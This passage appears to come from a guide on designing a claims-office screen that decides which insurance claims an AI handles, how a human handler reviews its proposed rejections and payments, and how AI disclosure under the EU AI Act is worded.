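The law probably also rules out a notice that a message "may come from a person or an AI", a compromise that looked attractive in the games run by Dvorak and colleagues. When an AI is conducting the exchange, that notice doesn't tell the recipient that it is. According to the European Commission, disclosure helps people calibrate their trust, although the bot experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Fines for breaking the disclosure rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the office can only choose how to word the notice.

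The amended Act requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. A general presentation might now be enough to comply, but handlers would learn more about when to delegate from practice on past claims.

### A delegation screen for the claims office

Suppose the office builds its screen around the threshold rule from the earlier example. The software assigns 700 clear windscreen claims and 100 burst-pipe claims to the AI, and 100 unclear windscreen claims and 100 slow-leak claims to the handler. The office can expect 953 of the 1,000 decisions to be correct.

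The AI may pay claims but not reject them. If it proposes to reject 50 of its 800, the handler reviews those 50 and a random 5% of the other 750, about 38 claims. She therefore opens 288 claims a month, plus any with payments large enough to need her approval.

| Element | What it shows | When it appears | Decision it serves | Sign that it should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "Unclear windscreens: handlers right on 85 of 100, AI on 67" | When she opens such a claim | Keep or delegate | The claims she delegates turn out worse than if she had kept them |
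| Question | "Do you know anything about this claim that is not in the file?" | Before any recommendation | Accept or overrule the AI | The answers almost never improve a decision |
| Reason for rejection | The policy clause and the matching lines of the report | After she answers the question, on proposed rejections only | Accept or overrule the rejection | She accepts more wrong rejections and hardly any more right ones |
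| Plan choice | "Repair or replace the floor?" | Before the agent starts work | What the agent should do | Her changes do not improve the outcome |
| Payment approval | Amount, recipient and letter | Before a payment over £500 | Pay or stop | She stops no planted errors that automatic limits miss |
| Stop button | Steps finished, pending and irreversible | Throughout the task | Let the agent continue or take over | None while the agent can act; redesign it if handlers repeat finished steps in drills |
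| Exception report | Estimates, missing documents, changes of plan and side effects | When the agent finishes | Which claims to check | Claims with exceptions contain no more errors than claims without |
| Change notice | "From Monday, delegate water damage claims unless there is underfloor heating" | After an update that changes who should decide | Keep or delegate | Handlers' choices already match the new rule |
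| AI notice | "I am an AI agent acting for your insurer" | At the start of the agent's first message to an outsider | Whether the recipient deals with the agent or asks for a person | None while the agent conducts the exchange |

The screen has no delegate button for slow leaks. The AI is right on half of them, which is no better than a coin toss because the only answers are "pay" and "reject". No comparison could therefore make delegation a good choice.

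The button may be useful for unclear windscreens. If the handler is right on only half of the 20 hardest cases, and the AI does no worse on those than on the rest, delegating them gains about three correct decisions a month. Delegating 20 at random would lose nearly four. Since the possible gain is small, the office should remove the button and the comparison unless handlers can show in practice sessions that they recognise the hard cases.

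The reason for rejection needs a similar check. The AI makes about 17 mistakes on its 800 claims. Suppose 6 of them are among the 50 rejections it proposes. If the handler overrules 4 of these 6 and also 2 of the 44 correct rejections, the office gains a net two correct decisions. If the stated reason is so convincing that she overrules only 1 of the 6, and still 2 of the 44, the office loses one. In that case, it should remove the reason and have her review the documents without it. She would still review every proposed rejection, because the claimant should have a person who can answer for the decision.

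On a typical claim, most of these elements never appear. Suppose the AI proposes to reject a burst-pipe claim because the plumber's invoice is dated two days before the reported leak. The screen first prompts the handler for anything she knows that isn't in the file. She remembers that the claimant rang on a Sunday and that a colleague logged the call on the Tuesday. The screen then shows the two dates, and she overrules the rejection. Before the agent arranges the work, it asks her whether to repair or replace the floor. Its first message to the builder opens with the AI notice, and the builder's £1,800 bill triggers a payment approval. When the agent finishes, its exception report lists one estimate, the age of the floor.

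The screen omits the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence score and its stated reasoning, all of which are commonly shown. Overall accuracy doesn't help with any remaining decision because software has already used the confidence score to assign the claims. The model's stated reasoning stays in the file, where an auditor or a handler investigating a complaint can open it.

The office can't test every version of this screen, since nine elements allow 512 combinations. It can always show the AI notice and the stop button and, once the screen is in use, hide one of the other seven elements at a time from a random half of the handlers. It should test hiding the payment approval only in a copy of the system where no money can move. An element can stay hidden if nobody misses it and hiding it doesn't lower the number of correct decisions or let more serious errors through.
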